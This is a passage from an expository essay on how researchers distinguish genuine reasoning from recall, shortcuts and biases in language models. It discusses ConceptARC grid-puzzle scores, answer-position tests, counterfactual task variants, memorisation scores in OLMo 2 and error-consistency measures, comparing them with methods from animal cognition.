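The smooth curve fits well, but so does a model with two classes of task. In the two-class model, the AI solves 90.3 per cent of queries in 64.2 per cent of the tasks, and 15.3 per cent of queries in the rest. This fit is not very impressive, because the model uses three adjustable numbers to match only three figures.

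The full range of scores is more informative. If the smooth curve is right, the model should solve four, five or six of the ten queries in about 21 per cent of tasks. If there are only two classes, it should do so in under 3 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues report that the share of tasks with at least a given number of correct answers falls steadily as that number rises. With only two classes, that share would hardly change between four and seven correct answers. Two sharply separated classes therefore look unlikely, but more classes could produce a steady fall.

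### Why the smooth curve does not prove graded competence

Qwen3.5-27B's varied success rates do not by themselves show that it has graded competence, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. The model solved 83.27 per cent of queries about finding the centre of something and only 33.30 per cent of those about counting. If a student solves most easy problems and few hard ones, we wouldn't usually conclude that the student half understands each problem.

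The smooth curve implies that success rates have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across tasks, while the averages for the 16 concepts have a standard deviation of only about 15. Success rates must therefore also vary a lot between tasks within the same concept.

Faulty tasks might explain some of the difficulty, but they can't account for most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures. Mondorf and colleagues had a research assistant check every task, and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. In a second check, the reviewer judged 99.75 per cent to be valid. For 68.88 per cent of the tasks, each of the ten queries had a correct answer from at least one of the models, yet Qwen3.5-27B fully solved only 23.17 per cent.

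Even a success rate of 60 per cent on a single task is ambiguous. The model answers each query separately, so it has to work out the rule afresh each time. It might find the right rule on 60 per cent of its attempts and a wrong one on the rest. It might use a narrower rule that happens to work for six of the ten grids, which would be partial abstraction. Or it might always find the right rule but sometimes colour cells wrongly when applying it.

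The simplest check that doesn't require looking inside the model is to repeat the queries. A model with a fixed but narrow rule should fail on the same four grids each time. A model that only sometimes finds the right rule should fail on different grids from one run to the next. Slips should also vary between runs, but they should be more common on grids with more cells to change. Mondorf and colleagues ran every query three times, so their data could support a rough first comparison.

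A model's score also depends on which tasks are used to test a concept. On the original ConceptARC, a set of 160 handmade tasks built around the same 16 concepts, Qwen3.5-27B solved 91.11 per cent of the counting queries and 95.56 per cent of those about "same" and "different". On the new tasks, it solved 33.30 and 36.27 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder, and suspect that some models were trained on the original ones, since these have been public since 2023. The counting score may also have dropped because the new tasks show the count as stripes laid over the grid, while the original ones usually show it as separate bars. If either explanation is right, neither score measures the model's grasp of counting in general.

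### More examples of each rule

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a model from scratch with about 18 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for Qwen3.5-27B. During training, it learned a separate code for each task from that task's three examples. They then tested it on the same ten queries. It solved 17.59 per cent of the queries, but solved all ten in only 2 per cent of tasks.

The researchers suspected that three examples had taught the small model partial rules or shortcuts, so they trained it again with 24 examples for each task. It then solved 77.4 per cent of the queries, and it solved all ten queries in 58.3 per cent of tasks. The last two columns of the table show how many tasks each model would fully solve under the two simple explanations.

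| Model | Queries solved | All ten solved | Predicted by the same chance on every query | Predicted by full mastery or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 3 examples | 17.59% | 2% | about 0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 3 examples | 63.48% | 23.17% | 1.1% | 63.5% |
| Small model, 24 examples | 77.4% | 58.3% | 7.7% | 77.4% |

With 24 examples, the small model is much nearer to all-or-none mastery. This resembles the result for pigeons that learned "same" and "different" from more and more pictures. Three examples may be compatible with many rules, including narrow ones that work only on similar grids. More examples eliminate some of the narrow ones, and a model that has learned the right rule should solve all ten queries.

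The small model trained on these tasks and had eight times as many examples of each, while Qwen3.5-27B had to work out each rule from three examples in its prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model is better at working out rules. A fairer comparison would give both models 24 examples. If Qwen3.5-27B also moved towards all-or-none scores, that would suggest that a lack of evidence about the rules had limited its earlier scores.

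### Reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions

Researchers can move the correct answer to a multiple-choice question while keeping the question the same. Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. They gave it 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and put the correct answer in each position in turn. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

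Radha and Goktas assume that the model answers by reasoning, memorisation or guessing. Reasoning always gives the right answer, and guessing gives it a quarter of the time. They use "memorisation" to mean that the model has learned to expect the answer in one position, such as A. They assume that this strategy always succeeds when the correct answer is at A, and a quarter of the time otherwise.

Let F be the model's accuracy on a question when the correct answer is in the favoured position, and E its accuracy when the answer is elsewhere. The shares of the three strategies are then

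- memorisation = (F − E) / 0.75
- reasoning = (E − 0.25) / 0.75
- guessing = 1 − memorisation − reasoning

For example, if the model is right 80 per cent of the time when the answer is at A and 45 per cent otherwise, memorisation has a share of 0.35 / 0.75, or about 47 per cent. Reasoning and guessing have about 27 per cent each.

Radha and Goktas estimated that when GPT-4o-mini was tested with the correct answer kept at A, B or C, memorisation and guessing each had a share of about 40 per cent and reasoning had less than 10 per cent. They concluded that accuracy often overstates how well a model reasons.

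But a preference for a position need not come from memorisation. A person who doesn't know the answer might tend to pick A without remembering the question. GPT-4o-mini seems to have had a general bias of this kind. When the correct answer was not D, it wrongly chose D in only about 10 per cent of trials, while the corresponding figure for each of the other positions was 20 to 25 per cent. Since this pattern held across many unrelated questions, it looks more like a bias in guessing than a memory of particular answers.

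A biased guesser can produce the accuracies in the example. Suppose a model reliably gets the answer 38 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, choosing A for 68 per cent of its guesses and dividing the rest equally among the other positions. It will be right 80 per cent of the time when the answer is at A and 45 per cent of the time when it is elsewhere. The formulas would attribute 47 per cent of its answers to memorisation, although it has memorised no positions.

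The method can also make the opposite mistake. A model that has memorised the text of an answer will choose it wherever it appears, and the formulas will count this as reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, reasoning gets a 60 per cent share on the question "What is the capital of France?", which most people answer from memory.

Radha and Goktas check their model by comparing the accuracy it predicts with the accuracy they observed, and find a close match for questions GPT-4o-mini got right more than 40 per cent of the time. This comparison doesn't really test the model, because the formulas calculate two independent shares from two accuracies. Putting the shares back into the model has to give the same accuracies, as long as none of the shares is negative.

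They also report that memorisation contributed to every question. But the estimated share of memorisation is zero only if the model is exactly as accurate with the correct answer in either position, and chance alone would usually produce some difference. The experiment measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the position of the answer. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the model gets an answer when position makes no difference.

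### Strategies in repeated answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so researchers can give it the same problem many times and see which methods it uses. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) tried to recover these methods without anyone labelling them, using sampled answers to many problems of the same kind rather than to a single problem.

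The researchers first trained small language models on six kinds of task, each with three ways to solve it. For example, a model could solve 3x + 6 = 21 by subtracting 6 and then dividing by 3, or by dividing everything by 3 and then subtracting 2. The researchers therefore knew which strategies there were to find, but didn't use this knowledge in the next stage.

They then adapted each model so that it worked in two steps. A router reads the problem and draws a hidden code, and a generator writes the answer using both the problem and the code. If the method succeeds, different codes lead to different strategies. In symbols, the probability of an answer y to a problem x is

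p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

Here z is the code, r(z | x) is the probability that the router draws it for this problem, and g(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator then writes y. The integral sums over all codes. This is much like the latent-class formula, with codes in place of classes, except that the shares can change from problem to problem.

A generator can fit the answers perfectly while ignoring the code, because the original model already produced the right mixture of answers without one. Something close to this happened when Altabaa and Lafferty used a standard training method. The adapted model still gave valid solutions, but the code was only weakly related to the strategy it used.

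Altabaa and Lafferty's solution relies on some words in an answer being harder to predict than others. After "3x + 6 = 21", the next step could be "3x = 15" or "x + 2 = 7", but once the model has written one of them, the rest is mostly predictable. They gave more weight in training to words that were hard for the original model to predict, which tend to come where the strategies diverge. The codes then matched the strategies much better, whereas emphasising the easy words made the match worse.

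To measure the match, they drew a code for one problem, reused it on another problem of the same kind, and checked whether both solutions followed the same method. They needed the second problem because, even if the codes sorted repeated answers to the first by strategy, the same code could have meant a different strategy on the second.

It is less clear how well this would work on strategies that nobody had trained into a model. In these tasks, the written steps show which method the model used, and every method leads to the right answer. Separating reasoning from recall is harder, because both may produce the same written steps. Altabaa and Lafferty also leave open whether their method extends beyond these artificial tasks.

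### Identifiability and new items

Several of these methods face the same identifiability problem as the two-step task. Two explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. In the two-step task, a planner with a wrong model of the task made the same choices as a mixture of planning and habit. The guesser with a preference for A and the generator that ignores its code are further examples.

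The ConceptARC-100 scores have an exact version of this problem. If p is the success rate on a task, the chance of any score out of ten depends only on p, p², up to p¹⁰. By a standard mathematical result, six classes of task, with suitable sizes and success rates, can match the averages of all these powers for any smooth spread of rates. The six classes would then predict exactly the same scores as the beta distribution, so adding more tasks could not distinguish between them.

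With more queries per task, say a thousand, the scores would bunch around six values if there were really six classes, and spread out if the success rates varied smoothly. ConceptARC-100 allows that many queries because a program generates the grids for each task. Researchers would still know only how the success rates are distributed, not why the model succeeds on one grid and fails on another.

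To find out why an animal or AI system succeeds on particular items, researchers need to use each explanation to predict the animal's or system's answers to held-out items, which were not used to fit that explanation. They should choose held-out items for which the explanations make different predictions. Setting aside a few items at random is not enough, because explanations that agree on the fitted items will often agree on similar ones too.

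Suppose a model solves six of the ten queries in the task with the yellow rectangle, and in all four of its failures the rectangle touches the edge of the grid. The model may have a narrow rule that works only when the rectangle has space on every side. But four grids usually have some feature in common, so a researcher who looks for one after seeing the failures will probably find one.

The researcher could then generate 50 new grids in which the rectangle touches the edge and 50 in which it doesn't, matched for size and number of red cells. If the model has the narrow rule, it should fail nearly all of the first 50 and solve nearly all of the second. If it has the full rule but makes occasional slips, it should do about equally well on both.

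## What changes of condition reveal

Conditions are versions of a test that differ in one feature, like the grids in which the rectangle touches the edge and the matched grids in which it doesn't. Researchers choose the feature to suit the explanations they want to compare. To test whether an AI model works out its answers or recalls them, they usually take a problem that was probably in the model's training data and make it less familiar.

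### Surface and structure

Take the problem "Ann has 3 bags of 4 apples. How many apples does she have?" A researcher can keep its structure and change its surface by asking about 3 crates of 4 bolts. They can also change the answer while keeping the surface almost the same, by giving Ann 3 bags of 5 apples. The table shows how a model would answer if it multiplied the numbers, and how it would answer if it had memorised the answer to the original problem.

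| Process | 3 crates of 4 bolts | 3 bags of 5 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the numbers | 12 | 15 |
| Recalls the answer from the wording | A guess | 12 |
| Recalls the answer from the numbers | 12 | A guess |

A model that recalls the answer from the numbers would pass the test with the bolts, so changing only the wording cannot rule out recall.

Over many problems, an animal or AI system that only applies a rule should be equally accurate on familiar and altered versions, while the accuracy of one that only recalls answers should collapse on the altered versions. If it uses a mixture of the two, its accuracy should fall on the altered versions but stay above chance.

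### Estimating how much recall contributes

Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of familiar problems and 60 per cent of altered ones. If it has nothing to recall for the altered problems, its rule must account for all of that 60 per cent. If the rule works equally well on familiar problems, it misses 40 per cent of them, but the model gets 30 of those 40 right anyway. Recall therefore supplies 30/40, or 75 per cent, of the answers the rule misses. In general,

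recall = (F − A) / (1 − A)

where F is the accuracy on familiar problems and A the accuracy on altered ones.

This estimate fails if the altered version is also harder to carry out. Suppose it adds one step, which the model gets right two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the model recalls no answers and that its rule succeeds on 90 per cent of familiar problems. It will solve 0.9 × 2/3, or 60 per cent, of the altered ones, but the formula would still attribute 75 per cent of the missed answers to recall. The table shows how the true figure depends on the added step.

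| Success on the added step | Rule's accuracy on familiar problems | Missed answers that recall supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 70% | 86% | 30% |
| 67% | 90% | 0% |

Towards the bottom of the table, a small mistake about the difficulty of the added step makes a very large difference to the estimate.

Familiarity might also improve the rule itself. A model that has seen far more sums in base 10 than in base 11 may make fewer slips in base 10 without remembering any particular sum. Accuracy would also fall but stay above chance if the model had a rule that worked only in some cases.

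Early tests of language models found such falls in performance. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven tasks with a changed rule, such as adding in base 9 or judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. It also used simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood the change. The models mostly did better than chance, but much worse than on the usual versions. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) separated several influences on performance by using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Slips in applying the rule should become more common as the shift gets longer, while recall should help most with a shift of 13, by far the most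 common online. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed both effects, and also did better when the hidden word was more probable. GPT-4's accuracy varied from 26 to 70 per cent with the probability of the answer, although it was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers. These results favour explaining the models' performance as a mixture of recall, a preference for probable words and a rule carried out with slips.

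### Checking for added demands

Researchers can check whether an altered problem is harder by giving both versions to people. If people also do worse on the altered version, some of the model's drop in performance may be due to added difficulty rather than reliance on recall. But if people do equally well on both, the altered version may still be harder for a model, because what is difficult for a model can differ from what is difficult for people.

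Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question or forgot part of it. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call such difficulties task demands, meaning challenges unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning a sum into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

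Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability. To test analogies, they either had the model write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers.

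Models generally scored higher on the less demanding test, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the next word, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

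Comparisons between models are hard to interpret when altered problems add demands of their own. If the alterations lower a small model's performance more than a large one's, the large model may have a more general rule, or it may just handle the added demands better. To tell which, a researcher would have to measure the demand separately in each model.

### Altered analogies

Researchers have long argued about added demands in tests of analogy. In 2023, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated many of these tests with altered problems on both people and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three models are now old, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

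In one kind of problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell made new alphabets by moving 2 to 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. For example, in an alphabet where "b" and "u" have swapped places, the letter after "a" is "u".

Across all the alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of the simplest problems, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well whichever alphabet they used, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. This difference between people and models was less clear on harder problems, where both did poorly even with the normal alphabet, so their scores could not drop as much.

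Another kind of problem is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell blank. The solver has to find the pattern and fill in the missing digits. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Subjects | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

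If we apply the recall formula to GPT-4, recall supplies about 64 per cent of the missed answers when the blank moves, but only about 9 per cent when symbols replace the digits. The comparison is rough because the symbol version left out patterns in which the digits rise or fall. But the formula seems to measure how much GPT-4 depends on whichever feature the researcher changed, rather than a fixed amount of recall.

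GPT-4 can't have relied mainly on memories of particular digits, or replacing them with symbols would have lowered its scores more. Its scores fit a rule of limited scope that carries over to new symbols but works best when the answer comes last. Learning to predict the next word gives a model a lot of practice at continuing patterns, and perhaps less at filling gaps in the middle. GPT-4 also correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple test problem, so it probably understood the altered task. GPT-3.5 located it in only six, so some of its errors may have come from misunderstanding the task.

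Lewis and Mitchell also used 18 story problems, in which the solver decides which of two stories is more like a third. In one problem, the story to be matched is about a mule that wants to find out whether some pears are rotten, cannot reach them and is disappointed. The better match is about a girl who wants to find out whether some records are bad but cannot afford them. In the other story, the girl cannot afford the records and consoles herself by thinking they are probably boring.

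In the original problems, the better match often followed the first story almost sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the better match to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70 per cent. GPT-4 and people may both have been using the resemblance, or the rewritten stories may have been harder to match. GPT-4's accuracy fell further, but its fall was five answers out of 36, which is too few to show that it depended on the resemblance more than people did.

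#### Does a new alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had credited GPT-3 with analogical reasoning, disputed what earlier experiments with altered alphabets had shown. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argued that a solver has to count to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to be bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to find the positions. On 120 problems with a shuffled alphabet, this version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

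Lewis and Mitchell reply that people can see which letter follows "b" in the new alphabet without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. GPT-4 also named the next letter correctly every time they asked, and the previous letter almost every time. But naming the next letter when asked is easier than noticing, while solving an analogy, that this relation is the one that matters.

GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning when it used code, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. Writing out the reasoning could have helped by itself. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would show how much of the improvement came from using code to count. Without that condition, GPT-4's scores on the altered alphabets could reflect a general rule that it couldn't carry out unaided, a narrower rule, or a mixture of a rule and recall.

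### Changed numbers and paraphrases

Changing a number in a familiar problem can show more about where a wrong answer came from than changing the alphabet does, because a model that recalls the original problem should give the old answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried this with three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The models could sometimes solve school maths problems even when the researchers left no room for written reasoning, so there was reason to suspect that they were recalling the answers.

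Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved in this way in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the answer should change, and separately paraphrased each problem without changing its numbers. The table gives the results for English, one of the 11 languages they tested, again without written reasoning.

| Model | Old answer after a number changed | Right answer after a paraphrase |
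|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 70% |
| 14 billion parameters | 27% | 86% |
| 32 billion parameters | 32% | 81% |

When the models could write out their reasoning, they gave the old answer to only 16 to 25 per cent of the changed problems and the right answer to nearly all the paraphrases.

Pure recall from the wording should have produced the old answer almost every time, so these results count against it. They also overstate how often the models recalled an answer. About 10 per cent of the changes accidentally left the answer the same. A model that gave the old answer to 30 per cent of all the changed problems, including every one where that answer was still right, gave it to only about 22 per cent of the rest. The figures also count a problem if any of ten attempts produced the old answer, so a model that gave it on 3.5 per cent of attempts would reach 30 per cent.

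Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. Supporting this conclusion requires knowing the models' accuracy on the changed problems as well as how often they repeat the old answers, because a model can abandon the old answer and still get the new one wrong.

The paraphrases are weaker evidence because they kept the numbers, so a model that recalled answers from the numbers would pass. But the scores below 100 per cent may not mean the new wording caused any difficulty. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts only about 89 per cent of the time, even if the wording never changes. Running the original problems again would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to chance.

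Overall, the results favour some kind of calculation with a contribution from recall, though the size of that contribution is uncertain.

### Rare numbers and the training text

Researchers usually have to guess which problems are familiar to a model. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) could check because they used OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They had it write out its reasoning and compared its accuracy on common and rare versions of four tasks.

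| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 82.0% | 25.6% |
| Calculating formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% |
| Counting items in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% |

For the maths problems, the recall formula gives 76 per cent, almost the same as in the invented example. But the rare versions used longer numbers, decimals or base 2. One change multiplied each number by one prime and added another, so 15 could become 13 × 15 + 17 = 212. Most people would find the new sums harder too, so the fall is weak evidence of recall. A better comparison would use common and rare numbers of the same length.

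The results for book titles are more suggestive. When OLMo 2 answered directly, it capitalised 87.5 per cent of the titles correctly in the common version and 47.8 per cent in the rare version, which asked for a capital at the start of the last word. When it wrote out the steps, its accuracy on the common version fell to 26.7 per cent. This drop is hard to explain if the model was applying a rule to each word, but makes sense if it normally recalls well-known titles whole and writing out the steps interferes with that recall.

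Li and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation in individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. For each token, they took the 20 candidates to which the model gave the highest probability and measured how closely their ranking matched how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training text. A score near 1 means the model gave higher probabilities to candidates that more often come next in that text. Two further scores used words from the question and from earlier in the model's answer.

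In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The token "5" scored 0.81 for the words just before it, but only 0.03 for the words in the question. The model seems to have continued a common phrase instead of counting.

On common versions, correct steps generally had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones, while on rare versions incorrect steps scored higher. This favours a mixture in which memorised phrases help when they fit the problem and mislead when they don't. The result for rare versions is more informative because in a common problem the right next word is often also the usual one, so even a model that followed a rule perfectly could get a high memorisation score.

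The scores also help to locate errors. In maths problems, the token with the highest score was wrong about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a random token. Li and colleagues report that the words just before a token were the main source of up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens. But they call a source the main one whenever its score is the highest of the three, even if all three are low, so the 67 per cent is not the share of errors that memorisation caused.

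### Changing the opponent in a game

A researcher can also keep the wording of a task fixed and change what it takes to succeed. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z. GPT-5, DeepSeek and 184 people each played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, which differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the other player.

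A fixed routine that beats one opponent should do badly against another that can exploit it. GPT-5 adjusted to the more sophisticated opponents and did better than people, which is evidence against a fixed routine. The result does not show whether GPT-5 relied on recall, because it may have read a great deal about how to beat such opponents, and the experiment had no less familiar game for comparison.

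In another game, Sohail and colleagues prompted models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned more with this prompt, and Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round. Yet Gemini's predictions were right less often than chance. The prompt must have helped it in some other way, perhaps by making it change its move more often, which was correlated with higher payoffs across the groups. A researcher who saw only the payoffs could have concluded that the prompt had revealed a hidden ability to predict the opponent's moves.

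## What errors and stated rules reveal

A wrong answer can reveal more than a right one about the process that produced it. For instance, if a problem's numbers are changed and a model still gives the original answer, the error suggests that the model recalled the original problem. Researchers can also ask people and language models which rule they used, then compare the stated rule with their answers.

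### Signature testing

Many processes can produce the same correct answer, so success alone can't identify which one was used. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) argued that this is why a century of testing whether animals can solve problems had led to much debate and little progress. He proposed looking instead for signatures, meaning the limits, errors and biases of a particular process. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to AI. A signature is most useful when only one of the candidate processes would produce it.

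*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes an example in which an animal sees two jars containing different mixtures of rewarding and unrewarding objects. An experimenter takes a hidden sample from each jar, and the animal chooses between the samples. The table uses invented numbers to show which jar each of three strategies would favour.

| Jar 1 | Jar 2 | Compare proportions | Avoid the jar with more unrewarding objects | Seek the jar with more rewarding objects |
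|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rewarding, 20 not | 20 rewarding, 80 not | Jar 1 | Jar 1 | Jar 1 |
| 80 rewarding, 40 not | 10 rewarding, 20 not | Jar 1 | Jar 2 | Jar 1 |
| 20 rewarding, 10 not | 40 rewarding, 80 not | Jar 1 | Jar 1 | Jar 2 |

Jar 1 is always the better choice, but an animal that passes only the first test could be using any of the three strategies. Bastos and Taylor report that capuchin monkeys seem to avoid the jar with more unrewarding objects, whereas great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare proportions. Kea also adjusted their choices when a barrier divided each jar and the objects lay unevenly above and below it. The jars had the same contents overall, so neither simpler strategy would favour one over the other.

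Researchers often can't tell why an animal fails a test. Apes, for example, did much better with the trap-tube when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. A signature partly avoids this problem. If a capuchin were merely distracted or confused by the jars, it should do badly on all three tests, not choose the wrong jar only on the second.

### Errors that word pairs predict

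Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, found a possible signature of this kind in a language model's grammar. They trained a small model of Meta's OPT type on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly during training on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each kind has 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher average probability per word.

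For 34 kinds, the model favoured the grammatical sentences from early in training, and for nine it came to favour them later. For the other 24, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences early on, and for 23 of these it still did at the end. If the model had simply failed to learn the rule, it should have had no consistent preference, so something else must have led it to favour the wrong sentences.

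Manna and colleagues suggest that early in training the model predicts each word mainly from the word just before it. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, because it leaves out whom Patrick is about to talk to. In a large collection of American English, though, "about" follows "is" roughly 650 times as often as "irritating" does. A process based only on neighbouring words would therefore favour the ungrammatical sentence, and the model generally did so in pairs like this one.

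The researchers then judged by hand whether word pairs would predict the model's preference for each kind of contrast, leaving out kinds where the preference was weak or the sentences were badly matched. They judged that word pairs predicted the preference in 12 of the remaining 14 kinds that the model persistently got wrong, and in all 30 that it got right from early on. Only the 12 failures favour word pairs over a grammatical rule, because both explanations predict the 30 successes. However, the researchers already knew which sentences the model favoured when they made these judgements, and they had not yet built a word-pair model to check them.

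The model tended to favour incorrect questions such as "Whose should Tonya wear hats?" over correct ones such as "Whose hats should Tonya wear?". The incorrect question contains the normal-looking pair "wear hats". When the noun was singular, the incorrect question contained the odd pair "wear hat", and the model strongly favoured the correct one. The grammatical rule is the same for singular and plural nouns, so a model that used it should not have been affected by the change.

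For one of the two exceptions, the model seems to have matched words like "herself" to the subject of the main clause, as in "Mary thinks that John hurt herself". This error depends on two words that are far apart, so it looks more like a wrong grammatical rule than a preference for common word pairs. The model may therefore have used different strategies for different kinds of sentence. It was less accurate overall than an older program that predicts each word from the previous four, and much weaker than current models, so larger models may not make the same errors.

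### Error consistency

Researchers can also compare the errors of two systems without first specifying a strategy. If the systems use the same strategy, they should tend to fail on the same items. But two very accurate systems will agree on most items whatever strategies they use, because both are usually right. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

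error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two systems each solve 80 of the same 100 items. By chance, we would expect both to be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, which is 68 per cent agreement. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. They share 12 errors instead of the 4 expected by chance. A value of 1 would mean that they failed on the same items, and a value of 0 would mean that they shared only as many errors as expected by chance.

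Systems with different strategies can still make the same errors because some items are harder for everyone. Suppose both systems always solve 50 easy items and each has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. They still average 80 per cent. They agree on all the easy items and on 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent overall. This gives an error consistency of 0.25 even if their strategies have nothing in common.

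It helps to compare the wrong answers themselves. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's errors with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a language disorder, after a stroke. The patients named 175 pictures. Someone shown a cat might answer "dog", which is related in meaning, or "mat", which sounds similar. The researchers induced errors in LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes both images and text, by adding random noise to its weights.

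LLaVA has no separate step for assembling the sounds of a word, so Yang and colleagues predicted that its errors of meaning would tend to fall on the same pictures as the patients', but that errors like "mat" and invented words unrelated to the target would not. Of eight types of response, six matched by picture, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two expected not to match had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.08.

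If the correlations arose only because some pictures are harder for everyone, all the types of error should have tended to correlate. The difference between types therefore suggests a more specific similarity between the model and the patients. But a correlation can also be low because the error is too rare to measure reliably on each picture, so the two low figures are less conclusive than the six higher ones.

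### The rules behind correct answers

Language models can give both an answer and a rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using the 160 grid puzzles of the original ConceptARC. Each puzzle has three test grids, which they counted as separate tasks, making 480.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, digits 0 to 9 stood for the cell colours. For each task, the model had to write a rule that explained the example grids and then produce the finished test grid. The researchers compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures in an earlier study.

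Team members sorted the rules into three classes. The examples below come from one puzzle, in which the solver must remove the top and bottom objects.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | Fits the example grids and uses the intended concept | Remove the top object and the bottom object (a person) |
| Correct-unintended | Fits the example grids in some other way | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number if they are equal, and remove the first two (Gemini) |
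| Incorrect | Does not fit all the example grids | Remove every shape of the smallest size (o3) |

Gemini's rule relied on the numerical order of the digits that stood for colours, although the colours have no order. It worked on the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong grid for the test. An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to choose the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often, which happened to stand for the right colour.

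The next table shows the results for the text version when the models could also run Python code. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| Subjects | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
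| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

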